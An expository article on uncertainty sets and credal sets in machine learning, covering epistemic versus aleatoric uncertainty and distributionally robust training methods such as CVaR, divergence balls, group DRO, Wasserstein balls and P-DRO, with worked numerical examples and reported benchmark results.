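# Uncertainty sets and credal sets in robust training of neural networks

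## Sets of distributions in place of one

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for every possible label. During training, engineers treat the examples as draws from one distribution of images and labels and fit the parameters to it. After training, the network returns one distribution over the labels for each new image. A set of distributions can replace the single one in either case. Engineers train against a set, called an *uncertainty set* or *ambiguity set*, because they want the network to still work when new data differ from the training data. To see how precisely the evidence determines the probabilities, they can have a model predict a set, called a *predictive credal set*.

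### What a single probability vector leaves out

Suppose a classifier with two labels returns (0.5, 0.5) for some input. The training data may have contained ten thousand similar inputs, half with each label, in which case the forecast is about as good as possible. Or the data may have contained no similar inputs, and the classifier returned (0.5, 0.5) only for lack of relevant data. Someone who sees only the vector can't tell which case it is.

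Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a coin to show how averaging hides ignorance. One observer knows that the coin's chance of heads, α, is 1/2. Another knows nothing about α and spreads belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1. To forecast the next toss, the second observer averages over these values and gets $\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 1/2$, the same forecast as the first. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called the observers' positions "two quite different states of knowledge".

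*Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which remains even with a perfect model. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Someone may be at 50/50 on whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail, as with a coin toss, but a dictionary can settle only the meaning of the word. The distinction depends on how the problem is set up. Two classes that overlap with one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added, in which case the apparent randomness was due to missing information. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. The two terms are therefore exact only once the inputs, the labels and the class of models are fixed.

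An agent forced to choose now may need only the averaged probability, as Bayesians often object, but many systems can decline to answer or ask for more data, and more data helps only where there is something left to learn. A Bayesian can also keep the whole distribution over α instead of averaging it out, which does distinguish the two observers. The difficulty is then the choice of prior, because even a uniform prior carries assumptions. Suppose the side of a cube is between 1 and 2. A uniform prior over the side gives a 50 per cent chance that the volume is below 3.375, but a uniform prior over the volume, which runs from 1 to 8, gives 34 per cent. If we specify only the range, 1 to 2 for the side converts to 1 to 8 for the volume without any added assumption. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) bases the general case for sets on the point that a set only separates plausible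 candidates from implausible ones, while a distribution over the candidates carries further assumptions.

A weakness of sets is that each candidate distribution is either in or out, so someone who could not justify one exact probability now has to justify an exact lower bound and an exact upper bound.

### Credal sets and their bounds

With K labels, a forecast is a vector of K probabilities, and the collection of all such vectors is the *probability simplex*:

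$$\Delta_{K-1} = \Big\{ (p_1,\dots,p_K) : p_k \ge 0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k = 1 \Big\}.$$

For three labels, the set of all probability distributions is a triangle, and each corner gives one label probability 1. A set of distributions is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its members p and q, meaning every mixture λp + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1. It is *closed* if it contains its boundary. A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions, all of which count as possible. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, take this definition from the philosopher Isaac Levi.

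Let f be any quantity that depends on the label, such as a loss or a payoff. Its *lower* and *upper expectation* over a credal set C are

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_{k} p_k f(k), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in C} \sum_{k} p_k f(k).$$

When f equals 1 on the labels in some event and 0 elsewhere, the lower and upper expectations are the lower and upper probabilities of that event. Each bound determines the other, since the upper expectation of f is minus the lower expectation of −f. If C has a single member, both bounds equal the ordinary expectation. If C is the whole simplex, which represents total ignorance, the bounds are the smallest and largest values of f.

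Requiring the set to be convex does not change these bounds. An expectation is linear in p, so the expectation under a mixture lies between the expectations under the distributions being mixed, and adding all the mixtures to a set leaves the minimum and maximum the same. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) use this in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* to shorten the computation. When a finite number of models generate the credal set, comparing those models is enough.

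With these definitions the two 50/50 forecasts come apart. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, starts from the label frequencies in n observations of the same input and takes all distributions within a distance r of them. The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

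the set contains the true label distribution with probability at least 1 − ε. Take two labels, an even split and ε = 0.05. Ten observations then leave the probability of the first label anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97, and ten thousand narrow it to between 0.485 and 0.515. With eight or fewer, the set is the whole simplex. The formula needs repeated observations of one input, however, and photographs hardly ever repeat. For an image classifier the set has to come from somewhere else.

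### Three networks and one image

Disagreement between trained networks is one common source of a set of distributions. Suppose an engineer trains three networks from different random starting values and shows each the same image, which belongs to class A, B or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
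| Upper probability | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Let the credal set consist of the three forecasts and all their mixtures. Each bound is then the smallest or largest entry in its column. The lower probabilities add up to 0.7 and the upper ones to 1.4, so neither row is a distribution. The networks give the event "B or C" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so its bounds are 0.3 and 0.5. Adding the separate bounds for B and C would give looser bounds of 0.2 and 0.7. The set thus holds more information than the three separate intervals, and some ways of building a set from several forecasts lose this extra information.

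The networks are usually averaged, which gives about (0.60, 0.23, 0.17). Three networks that all returned exactly this vector would have the same average, so averaging hides disagreement, just as it hid ignorance about the coin. González-García and colleagues propose measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Their measure of aleatoric uncertainty is the distance from a forecast to the nearest corner of the simplex, which in total variation is 1 minus the largest probability. This distance is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three networks, so aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0.3 to 0.5. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two members of the set. Networks 2 and 3 are furthest apart, at 0.3, so epistemic uncertainty is 0.15. It would be zero if the networks agreed, however random the label was.

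Expectations work the same way. Suppose that treating the image as an A gives a loss of 0 if it is an A, 1 if it is a B and 5 if it is a C. The expected loss is 0.7 under network 1, 0.9 under network 2 and 1.6 under network 3, so the lower and upper expectations are 0.7 and 1.6. If the losses for B and C are swapped, the expected losses become 1.1, 2.1 and 0.8, and network 2 now gives the highest instead of network 3. Which member of the set is worst therefore depends on the loss.

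The intervals show how much three particular networks disagree, but networks with the same data and design can make the same mistake. Caprio and colleagues, who also build their predictive set from several networks, state that this set contains the true label distribution if the true process that generated the data belongs to the set of processes their networks describe. Without that assumption, the upper probability of 0.3 for C does not guarantee that the true probability is at most 0.3.

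### Training against one distribution or against many

Write θ for the parameters of a network and ℓ(θ; x, y) for its loss on an input x with label y. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary way of training, and *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) solve these two problems:

$$\text{ERM:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{DRO:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

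ERM trains the parameters θ to minimize the average loss on the N training examples. DRO uses an uncertainty set 𝒰 of joint distributions over inputs and labels, and trains θ to minimize the largest expected loss under any distribution in 𝒰. This largest expected loss is called the upper expectation of the loss.

If 𝒰 contains only the distribution of the training data, DRO is ERM. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the opposite extreme, where 𝒰 contains every distribution over the possible cases and the objective guards against the single worst case. Useful sets lie between these extremes. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that a set is useful because the exact distribution is rarely known and optimisation is sensitive to errors in it. In machine learning, one form of this problem is called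 overfitting.

The two objectives can favour different networks. In a hypothetical example, 90 per cent of the training photographs were taken by day and 10 per cent at night. The first of two candidate networks has an average loss of 0.2 by day and 1.2 at night, and the second has 0.3 by day and 0.6 at night. On the training mix, the first has an average loss of 0.30 and the second 0.33, so ERM picks the first. If the uncertainty set contains every mix with 5 to 50 per cent night photographs, the worst mix for both networks is the one with 50 per cent, where the first has a loss of 0.70 and the second 0.45. DRO therefore picks the second, although its loss on the training mix is 0.03 higher. The maximum is easy to find here, but finding it for large sets of distributions is a separate computational problem.

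### Why robust training does not yield a predictive set

The network trained with DRO in the day-and-night case still returns one probability vector per photograph. The uncertainty set is used only in training, to choose θ. Conversely, the three networks in the table give a predictive credal set even if each was trained with plain ERM, which uses no uncertainty set.

The uncertainty set and the predictive set can both be credal sets, and authors often use the same words for both, so they are easy to confuse. Each member of the uncertainty set describes a whole population of labeled images, while each member of the predictive set gives the label probabilities for one image. The size of one set is a poor guide to the size of the other. For example, the day-and-night set contains infinitely many populations, but they differ only in how often each sort of photograph appears. If a photograph reveals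 whether it was taken by day, all these populations imply the same label probabilities for it, so its predictive set is a single point.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, need both kinds of set. They start from conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction δ of cases. CVaR is a worst case over data distributions, because it equals the highest average loss under any reweighting that gives no case more than 1/δ times its original weight. Minimising it amounts to ignoring losses below some threshold. In one of their examples, the true label probabilities at an input are (0.8, 0.2), the loss is logarithmic and the threshold is 0.5. The best forecast is then about (0.61, 0.39), because at 0.61 the loss on the first label is already down to 0.5 and a higher probability brings no further gain. Risk aversion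 moves the forecast towards the middle but still produces a single forecast, so a user who sees 0.39 cannot tell whether it reflects a frequency, deliberate caution or a shortage of data.

They add the second kind of set because CVaR reweights an estimated distribution. If the estimate is wrong, the true distribution may not be among those that reweighting can produce, and the worst case over those gives no protection against it. They compute a credal set of label distributions at each input and take the worst case over that set as well. A decision rule then turns the credal set into a single forecast.

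### Origins

The two kinds of set come from different literatures. Levi used convex sets of probabilities to describe the beliefs of someone whose evidence does not single out one distribution, most fully in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets the bounds as prices. The lower expectation of a gamble is the highest price at which a person is sure to buy it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which they are sure to sell it. Walley also worked out when such prices are consistent with one another, a condition he called coherence. In machine learning, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites Zaffalon's 2002 credal classifier, which extends Bayesian classifiers from single posterior probabilities to sets of them.

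Judging a choice by its worst distribution has a basis in economics. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 blue balls and the other with an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, even at equal or worse odds. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler accommodated such preferences in 1989 with maxmin expected utility. *Cost-efficient Payoffs under Model Ambiguity* (2022) writes the value of a payoff X under this rule as the minimum of E[u(X)] over a set of probability distributions, where u is the person's utility function. The person chooses the payoff with the largest minimum. If loss is negative utility, this is the DRO objective.

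The same calculation had appeared earlier in operations research. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and maximised the expected profit under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. In 1973 Soyster proposed guarding against a set of parameter values with no probabilities attached, an idea that Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and others revived in the late 1990s as robust optimisation. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by those two numbers keeps implausible members however much data comes in. In 2013 Ben-Tal and co-workers instead used all distributions within a chosen distance, or radius, of a reference distribution, typically that of the observed data. The radius can shrink as the data accumulate.

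## Worst-case training over data distributions

An ordinary training step computes the gradient of the average loss and moves the network's parameters θ a little in the opposite direction. A robust training step first finds the distribution in the uncertainty set that gives the current network its highest expected loss, then moves θ as if the data came from that distribution. The part of the program that finds this worst distribution is called the *adversary*. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) describes the step for N training examples. The program evaluates all N losses, finds the allowed weights that make the weighted loss highest, and adds up the N gradients with those weights. How hard the worst distribution is to find, and what the trained network gains from using it, both depend on which distributions the set contains.

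### A cap on every weight

The simplest sets contain only reweightings of the training data. The set behind CVaR, which caps each weight at 1/δ times its original value of 1/N, is one of them. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i and qᵢ for its new weight:

$$\text{CVaR}_\delta = \max_{q}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i \;:\; q_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i = 1,\ \ q_i \le \frac{1}{\delta N}\Big\}.$$

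Sorting the losses is enough to find the maximum. The adversary gives the largest loss the highest weight allowed, then the next largest, and so on until the weights add up to 1. Suppose a network has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.2 on eight examples, with a mean of 0.60. At δ = 0.5 no weight may exceed 1/4, so the four largest losses get 1/4 each and the CVaR is 1.05. At δ = 0.25 the limit is 1/2, so the two largest losses get 1/2 each and the CVaR is 1.60.

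The same number has a second formula, which Levy and colleagues call a standard duality relationship:

$$\text{CVaR}_\delta = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\delta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\Big\}.$$

Here η is a threshold, and only losses above it contribute to the sum. At δ = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, the losses 1.0 and 2.2 exceed the threshold by 0.4 and 1.6, so the formula again gives 0.6 + 2.0/2 = 1.60. The formula replaces a maximum over N weights with a minimum over one number, so ordinary methods can minimise over θ and η together.

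Evaluating every loss before every step is too slow for a large training set, so engineers train networks on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data. An obvious shortcut is to take the worst case within each batch. This underestimates the true worst case on average, because many batches contain few of the hard examples. With δ = 0.5 and batches of two drawn with replacement from the eight losses, the CVaR of a batch is the larger of its two losses. The average over all such batches is 0.92, below the true value of 1.05. With batches of one it falls to 0.60, the average loss that ERM minimizes. Levy and colleagues prove that for batches of size n the error is at most of the order of 1/√(δn), so a small δ needs large batches. In their experiments, with linear models on digits and on the ImageNet photographs, the error was negligible at a batch size of 10, and training took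 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than the method that uses all the data. Their proofs assume that the loss is convex in the parameters, which rules out poor local minima, but the loss of a neural network is not convex.

Engineers still use the batch version for neural networks. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train on only the fraction δ of each batch with the highest losses. They keep δ at 0.5 or above, since δ = 0.3 would leave only 38 examples from a batch of 128. They warn that so few examples can cause large, erratic updates that destabilise training, especially early on. They train several networks at different values of δ and use the networks' disagreement as a predictive set.

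### Divergence balls

Instead of capping each weight, one can limit how far the weights move overall. Let rᵢ = Nqᵢ be the factor by which the weight of example i changes. An *f-divergence ball* of radius ρ contains all reweightings with

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(r_i) \le \rho,$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Two common choices are f(r) = (r − 1)², the χ² divergence, and f(r) = r ln r, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

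Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give the worst weights for both. Under the χ² divergence a weight changes in proportion to how far the loss is from the mean, and the worst-case loss is

$$\text{mean} + \sqrt{\rho \cdot \text{variance}},$$

provided ρ is small enough that no weight turns negative. Training against this ball therefore amounts to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on its spread. Under the KL divergence the weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\gamma}$, and a short numerical search finds the γ that makes the divergence equal to ρ.

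For the eight losses, the factors rᵢ come out as follows.

| Set | 0.1 (twice) | 0.2 (twice) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| CVaR, δ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| CVaR, δ = 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.60 |
| χ² ball, ρ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.69 | 1.07 |
| KL ball, γ = 1 (ρ = 0.37) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 3.66 | 1.27 |

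The χ² ball and CVaR at δ = 0.5 give almost the same worst-case loss with very different weights. CVaR ignores the easier half of the data and weights the rest equally, while the χ² ball keeps every example and puts about a third of the total weight on the hardest. If that example is mislabeled, the network trains heavily on a wrong label. Choosing ρ is a separate problem. If the ball is too large, it contains distributions that no network can handle. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) gives the extreme case for two labels, where the new distribution swaps their probabilities at every input and the new task contradicts the original.

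### Why the ball can leave the classifier unchanged

Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate, which is the average of the *0-1 loss* (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one). Hu and colleagues prove that, for this loss, the worst case over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does, as long as the worst case stays below 1. All of a classifier's errors have the same loss, so the adversary has no reason to give one more weight than another, and the worst-case error depends only on the error rate e on the training distribution. With CVaR it is e/δ, up to a maximum of 1. With a χ² ball of radius 0.5, an error rate of 5 per cent gives a worst case of 20 per cent, and 10 per cent gives 31 per cent. Two classifiers with equal error rates therefore have the same worst-case error, even if the errors of one are spread evenly and those of the other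 all fall on night photographs.

Training replaces the 0-1 loss with a smoother one, such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Hu and colleagues prove two further results for this case. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, robust training gives the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution, at every input that keeps some weight in the worst case. With finite data and any model that has a single output, including a neural network, a point where the gradient of the robust objective is zero is also a zero-gradient point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more. The steeper loss can change the classifier when the model is limited, but this makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers and need not make it more robust to a shift in the data. Regression uses the same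 loss for training and testing, so the steeper loss can make a regression model more robust to such a shift.

Hu and colleagues blame the mismatch between the two losses and the adversary's freedom to raise the weight of any example independently of the others. They propose sorting the examples into groups and reweighting all members of a group by the same factor. Someone who knows how the data might change has to supply the groups, which could be the classes themselves or the times and places of collection.

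Hu and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with linear models, a KL ball of radius 0.5 and the classes as groups. On the *adult* dataset, ERM had an ordinary error of 15.3 per cent and a worst-case error over class mixes of 30.4 per cent. The unrestricted ball gave almost the same results, 15.4 and 30.4 per cent. The group method had a higher ordinary error, 18.7 per cent, but a much lower worst-case error, 19.1 per cent. It lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets and left it unchanged on the eighth. The unrestricted ball did worse than ERM on several datasets, although on the small *blood* dataset it cut the worst-case error from 62.3 to 53.5 per cent. Hu and colleagues expected the group method to have the lowest worst-case error, because only that method had trained on the kind of set used to measure it.

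### Mixtures of known groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, drop the ball and allow every mixture of the groups. If $P_1,\dots,P_m$ are the distributions of the m groups, the uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1\Big\}.$$

The expected loss on a mixture of groups never exceeds the largest group loss, so the worst case lies at a corner of the set, where all the weight is on one group. *Group DRO* therefore minimises the largest group loss.

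Suppose the eight losses fall into three groups: A with 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, B with 0.2 and 1.0, and C with 0.6 and 2.2. The group means are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4, so the worst case over group mixtures is 1.4. CVaR at δ = 0.25 was higher, at 1.60, because it averages the losses 1.0 and 2.2, which belong to different groups. An adversary limited to group mixtures cannot put all the weight on those two losses, because raising the weight of the 2.2 also raises the weight of the 0.6 in the same group.

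Training on whichever group is currently worst makes the process jump between groups, and Sagawa and colleagues saw instability with an earlier method of this kind. Their algorithm shifts the group weights gradually:

1. Pick a group g and an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
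3. Move θ against the gradient of ℓ, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

If the three groups start with equal weights and η_q = 1, the weights become 17, 26 and 57 per cent after one visit to each group with losses equal to the group means. Training takes less than 5 per cent longer than with ERM. For convex losses, the gap between the worst-case loss and its minimum shrinks as 1/√T over T steps.

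### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label in the training data. In Waterbirds, which they built from existing photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to classify the hair colour of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and examples with words such as "never" are usually contradictions. They used a ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, both standard networks at the time.

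Large networks like these can fit every training example almost perfectly. Once all the losses are near zero, the largest group loss is too, so ERM has already solved the group DRO problem on the training data. Performance is still worse on test data than on training data, slightly on average and much more for rare groups. Regularisation keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so ERM and group DRO can then give different results. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds, a penalty on large parameters thousands of times stronger than usual for ResNet50, and *early stopping*, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

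| Regularisation | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement under standard regularisation. That holds for CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds they report a gain of 17 points. Group DRO had a larger effect under stronger regularisation. When a network cannot fit all the training data, ERM leaves most of the errors in the small groups. Under the strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 36 per cent with ERM, against 97.5 per cent with group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average test accuracy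 by one to three points.

Small groups still overfit more than large ones. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by trial. The term is larger for small groups, so training drives their losses lower. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on CelebA.

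Fixing the weights in advance, for example by sampling all groups equally often, would take less computation. After similar tuning of both methods, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 on CelebA, against 91.4 and 88.9 for group DRO. Most of the gain over ERM on these image tasks therefore came from giving rare groups more weight, and the rest from adjusting the weights during training. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8, below ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7.

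For convex losses, some fixed weighting of the groups always gives the robust solution, but for neural networks there may be no such weighting. Suppose three candidate networks have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Group DRO selects the third because its worst-group loss is lowest. No fixed weighting would select it, because its weighted average is always 0.6 and one of the other two always has an average of 0.5 or less.

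### Moving the data points

All the sets so far reweight training examples. A *Wasserstein ball* also contains distributions that put probability on inputs outside the training data. Let c(z, z₀) be the penalty for moving a data point from z₀ to z, often the squared distance between them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average penalty for turning one into the other by moving probability. The ball contains every distribution within a distance ρ of the training data.

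This set is far too large to search directly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from a duality result that splits the problem into a separate search for each example:

$$\max_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)] = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)\Big\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\max_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big\}.$$

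Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of the training data and γ sets the penalty for moving it. The eight losses alone no longer determine the worst case, which also depends on how each loss changes when the input moves. Suppose that near some example the loss rises by 2 for each unit of movement, and the penalty is γ times the squared distance, with γ = 5. Moving the point by t then gains 2t − 5t², which is largest at t = 0.2. Where the loss rises by only 0.5 per unit, the best move is 0.05. The adversary therefore moves an example further when its loss is more sensitive to changes in the input.

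Sinha and colleagues fix γ instead of ρ. Each training step draws an example, changes its input by gradient ascent on the loss minus a penalty for moving, and then updates θ on the changed example. An infinite penalty for changing the label keeps the label fixed. If the loss varies smoothly with the input and γ is large enough, the inner problem has a single peak and the ascent finds it quickly. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. For networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) and so have a kink at zero, they show that finding the worst change is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. They recommend smooth units instead. The right-hand side of the duality formula is a minimum over γ, so evaluating it at any single γ after training gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

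The procedure closely resembles *adversarial training*, an earlier method for defending image classifiers against changes too small for people to notice. Adversarial training lets every input move by up to a fixed distance ε, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits how far inputs move on average across the dataset, so one image can move a long way while another does not move at all. Both methods have to search for the changed inputs, and for standard networks neither can guarantee finding the worst ones.

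Because this method changes the inputs, the worst-case loss does not vanish when the network fits the original examples. Sagawa and colleagues note this difference from group DRO. However, the method protects against small changes to individual inputs, and a photograph of a waterbird on land differs from one of a waterbird at sea by more than that.

### A generative model as the adversary

Group labels can be expensive to collect, and if the groups are demographic, collecting them raises ethical problems too. Without them, the adversary has either full freedom over the weights or a cost function for inputs. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proposed to let a second neural network represent the worst distribution. Their method, *parametric DRO* or P-DRO, uses a generative model $q_\psi$ with parameters ψ, which assigns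 a probability to every pair of text and label, and solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\psi:\ \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\,\|\,p)\le\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_\psi}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The uncertainty set is defined implicitly as the distributions that the second network can represent and whose KL divergence from the data distribution p is at most κ. The hope is that a language model can raise the probability of a recognisable kind of text more easily than that of a few unrelated hard examples.

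Solving the problem as written fails, and Michel and colleagues make several changes. Training the classifier on text from the adversary would expose it to nonsense whenever the adversary is poor. They therefore train it on real examples with weights $q_\psi/q_{\psi_0}$, where $q_{\psi_0}$ is the same generative model fitted to the unweighted data. The adversary starts at ψ₀, so the first step is identical to ERM. They also replace the limit κ with a penalty of strength τ. With this penalty, and no limit on what the adversary can represent, the worst distribution would be proportional to $p\,e^{\ell/\tau}$, which has the same form as for the KL ball. The adversary learns to imitate that distribution by minimising

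$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta;x,y)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\Big],$$

where Z, the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$, keeps the weights on a common scale. This is ordinary language-model training with more weight on the examples that the classifier gets wrong. At τ = 0.01, the value used in most of the tests, an example whose loss is higher by 0.05 counts about 150 times as much. Strictly, the formula minimises the KL divergence in the reverse direction, which Michel and colleagues admit is a crude approximation. Both networks take one gradient step on each batch, simultaneously and not in turns.

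These changes mattered in a small test with a linear classifier and 10,000 points from two domains, one 50 times rarer than the other. ERM had 84.7 per cent accuracy on average and 49.8 per cent on the worse domain. Training on the original problem, with no limit on the adversary, diverged in every run and ended near 50 per cent on both measures. An approximate KL limit raised accuracy on the worse domain to 58.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs. With the modified adversary loss, it reached 64.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

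In a larger test, Michel and colleagues created BiasedSST by adding the word "so" to the start of 95 per cent of the negative film reviews and 5 per cent of the positive ones in a sentiment dataset. A classifier can then score well in training by detecting only "so". ERM had an average accuracy of 95.1 per cent, but its accuracy was 2.2 per cent in the worst of the four groups formed by label and presence of the added word. P-DRO reached 35.0 per cent in the worst group and 84.2 per cent on average. Group DRO, which was given the true groups, reached 67.7 per cent in the worst group and 77.9 per cent on average.

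Choosing when to stop training mattered as much as the training itself. When Michel and colleagues kept the version of the network with the best average accuracy on held-out data, its accuracy on the worst group was zero. They then saved the adversary at regular points in training, discarded adversaries too far from the data, and kept the classifier whose highest loss over the remaining ones was lowest. This raised worst-group accuracy to 31.3 per cent. Selection with the true group labels gave 51.0 per cent, so training had produced a much better version that the adversary-based method failed to identify.

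Michel and colleagues also tested P-DRO on two collections of tweets, where classifiers tend to link the dialects of minority groups with toxicity. Each group combined a label with a dialect predicted by an automatic classifier, a stand-in for real demographic data. On the smaller collection, DWMW17, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.2 per cent with ERM to 69.1 with P-DRO, with no loss in average accuracy. On the larger one, FDCL18, it rose from 19.6 to 30.3, but with a deviation of 10 points between runs. When a small held-out sample with group labels was used to choose between networks, P-DRO reached 47.6 on FDCL18 and ERM reached 34.1, which is higher than P-DRO's result without those labels.

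### Learning the weights directly

A generative model is a roundabout way to get weights, because the classifier only ever needs the ratio between the worst distribution and the data distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022), Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig model that ratio itself. Their *ratio-based* method, RP-DRO, can use almost any network that returns one score per example. If the scores in a batch of n examples are $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the weights are

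$$\tilde r_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_n}},$$

and the two networks respectively minimise and maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde r_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) \;-\; \tau\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde r_i\log\tilde r_i.$$

The division makes the weights in each batch add up to 1. Without it, the adversary could raise the loss by increasing all the weights. The second term is the KL penalty, and its strength τ is the only new setting to tune. An example's weight now depends on the batch it is in, and with a batch of one the method reduces to ERM. On BiasedSST, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5 per cent with batches of 4 to 44.2 per cent with batches of 64.

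The main experiments compare RP-DRO with most of the sets described above. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Only the method in the last row uses group labels.

| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 19.6 | 68.3 | 40.3 |
| χ² ball | 4.7 | 15.7 | 68.5 | 41.8 |
| CVaR | 24.4 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| KL ball | 28.1 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
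| P-DRO | 35.0 | 30.3 | – | – |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Group DRO | 67.7 | 55.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

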